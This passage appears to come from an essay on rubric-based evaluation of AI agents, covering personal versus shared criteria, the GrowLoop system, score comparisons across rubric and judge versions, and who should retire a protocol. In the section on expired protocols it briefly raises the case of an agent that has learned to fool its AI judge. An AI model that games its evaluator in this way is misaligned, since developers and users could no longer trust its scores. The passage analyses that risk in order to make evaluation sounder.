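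Rubrics that people wrote themselves caught about as many failures as the new rubrics in the abstracts, but fewer in the charts. The comparison gave the new rubrics an advantage, because each person wrote only one general rubric for all 20 tasks. The abstract writers were PhD students experienced in academic writing, while Wang and colleagues suspect that the chart makers had less training and motivation to write good rubrics.

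About 70% of the criteria were shared, meaning that more than 60% of the other users' rubrics for the same task covered them. The rest were more personal. For example, one expert might like numbered points in an abstract while another avoids them. Developers who add every correction to a common rubric would therefore train the agent on one person's taste and penalise it for meeting another's. They could keep personal criteria in separate rubrics, but a criterion that only one person mentions may reflect an error the others missed rather than that person's taste.

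Lin and colleagues built GrowLoop to evaluate how human-like a chatbot's conversation is. It starts from a small set of human judgements. Three experts rated 200 replies in 50 conversations, and the researchers kept only conversations where the experts agreed about every reply. AI agents wrote a rubric from these ratings and revised it wherever an AI judge using it disagreed with the experts. With the finished rubric, the judge's ratings matched the experts' on 86% of the replies.

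The 86% figure probably overstates how well the rubric would do on new replies, because the agents had revised it to fit the replies it was tested on. The selected conversations were also unusually clear. In a later set, all three experts agreed on only 364 of 712 replies. Where experts disagree, GrowLoop requires only that the AI judge's verdict be reasonable. This avoids treating one expert's taste as the truth, but makes it hard to prove the judge wrong.

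Lin and colleagues specify when the system must ask people for more ratings. It can clarify an existing criterion or make the test conversations harder on its own. If a recurring failure doesn't fit the existing criteria, people must rate new examples before the system adds a criterion. This uses people's time where it is most valuable, but it relies on an AI agent to decide whether a failure fits. If the agent wrongly files a new problem under an old criterion, the system won't request the ratings needed to add a new one.

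### Comparing scores across versions

Comparing scores from different versions of a rubric can also be misleading. By Wang and colleagues' figures, a company that switched from the model-written rubrics for abstracts to the ones that drew on corrections would report a 16-point decline for identical work.

The solution is to keep the old answers and score both agents with both rubrics. Suppose the results are:

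| | Old rubric | New rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's agent | 80 | 55 |
| This year's agent | 92 | 70 |

The new agent scores 12 points higher than the old one on the old rubric and 15 points higher on the new one. But if the company published only the current score each year, its agent would seem to have fallen from 80 to 70. If the new agent had scored higher on one rubric and lower on the other, the company would have to look at individual criteria. The new agent might have stopped doing something that earned points only on the old rubric, and people would need to decide whether that still mattered.

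The judge also has to stay the same for scores to be comparable. On one test, the small judge used in training picked the better answer 46.0% of the time with EvoLM's rubrics, while a larger judge did so 62.4% of the time. The rubric generator was the same in both cases, so a company that upgraded its judge and rubric together couldn't tell which had changed the scores.

Guan and colleagues used their fixed base rubrics to plot progress throughout training while the other criteria changed. These rubrics give a consistent measure until the agent meets nearly all their criteria, after which they can no longer show improvement. A company could then add harder tasks to the reference set, as long as it scored some agents on both the old and new sets. It should also keep some of the reference tasks out of training so that the agent can't learn to satisfy them. The reference set serves the same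 purpose as the frozen references used to measure drift in human ratings.

GrowLoop doesn't yet have such a reference. Lin and colleagues leave both frozen test sets and rules for returning to an earlier version for future work. Their system also adjusts its test conversations until the strongest model's average score is between 60 and 75 out of 100. This keeps the test difficult enough to be useful, but also keeps the top score in roughly the same range however much the models improve.

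### Who decides that a protocol has expired?

RACE leaves this decision to software, which is sensible for small changes during training. But high, nearly equal scores can mean that the criteria are too easy, that the agent has mastered the task, or that it has learned to fool the judge. Harder criteria help in the first case. In the second, they may make the agent optimize for trivial differences, and in the third, they won't help if the judge keeps missing the same errors.

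A protocol can also become unreliable before its scores bunch together. WMT's 2020 ratings still ranked the ten translations, but they put a good human translation last, and the ranking alone gave no sign of the error. Freitag and colleagues discovered it by having better raters judge the same translations. A developer who waits for scores to saturate could miss this kind of failure, so it would be safer to repeat such a comparison regularly.

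Developers are well placed to notice when a rubric has stopped being useful, but they also have a reason to keep a protocol that makes their agent look good and to drop criteria it fails. Someone outside the training team should therefore approve the removal of any important criterion. Adding a criterion usually needs less scrutiny, provided the old ones stay in force and the new one doesn't penalise good work.

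Experts can settle whether an answer is accurate, but users should have more say over how long or friendly it should be, because experts have no special authority on those questions. For advice that could injure someone, the experts' criteria should remain even if users consistently prefer answers that ignore them.

This arrangement depends on having experts who can find errors that ordinary raters miss. Translation still had such experts in 2021. Without them, or some way to check the outcome, evaluators can see that two protocols give different results but can't tell which one to keep.
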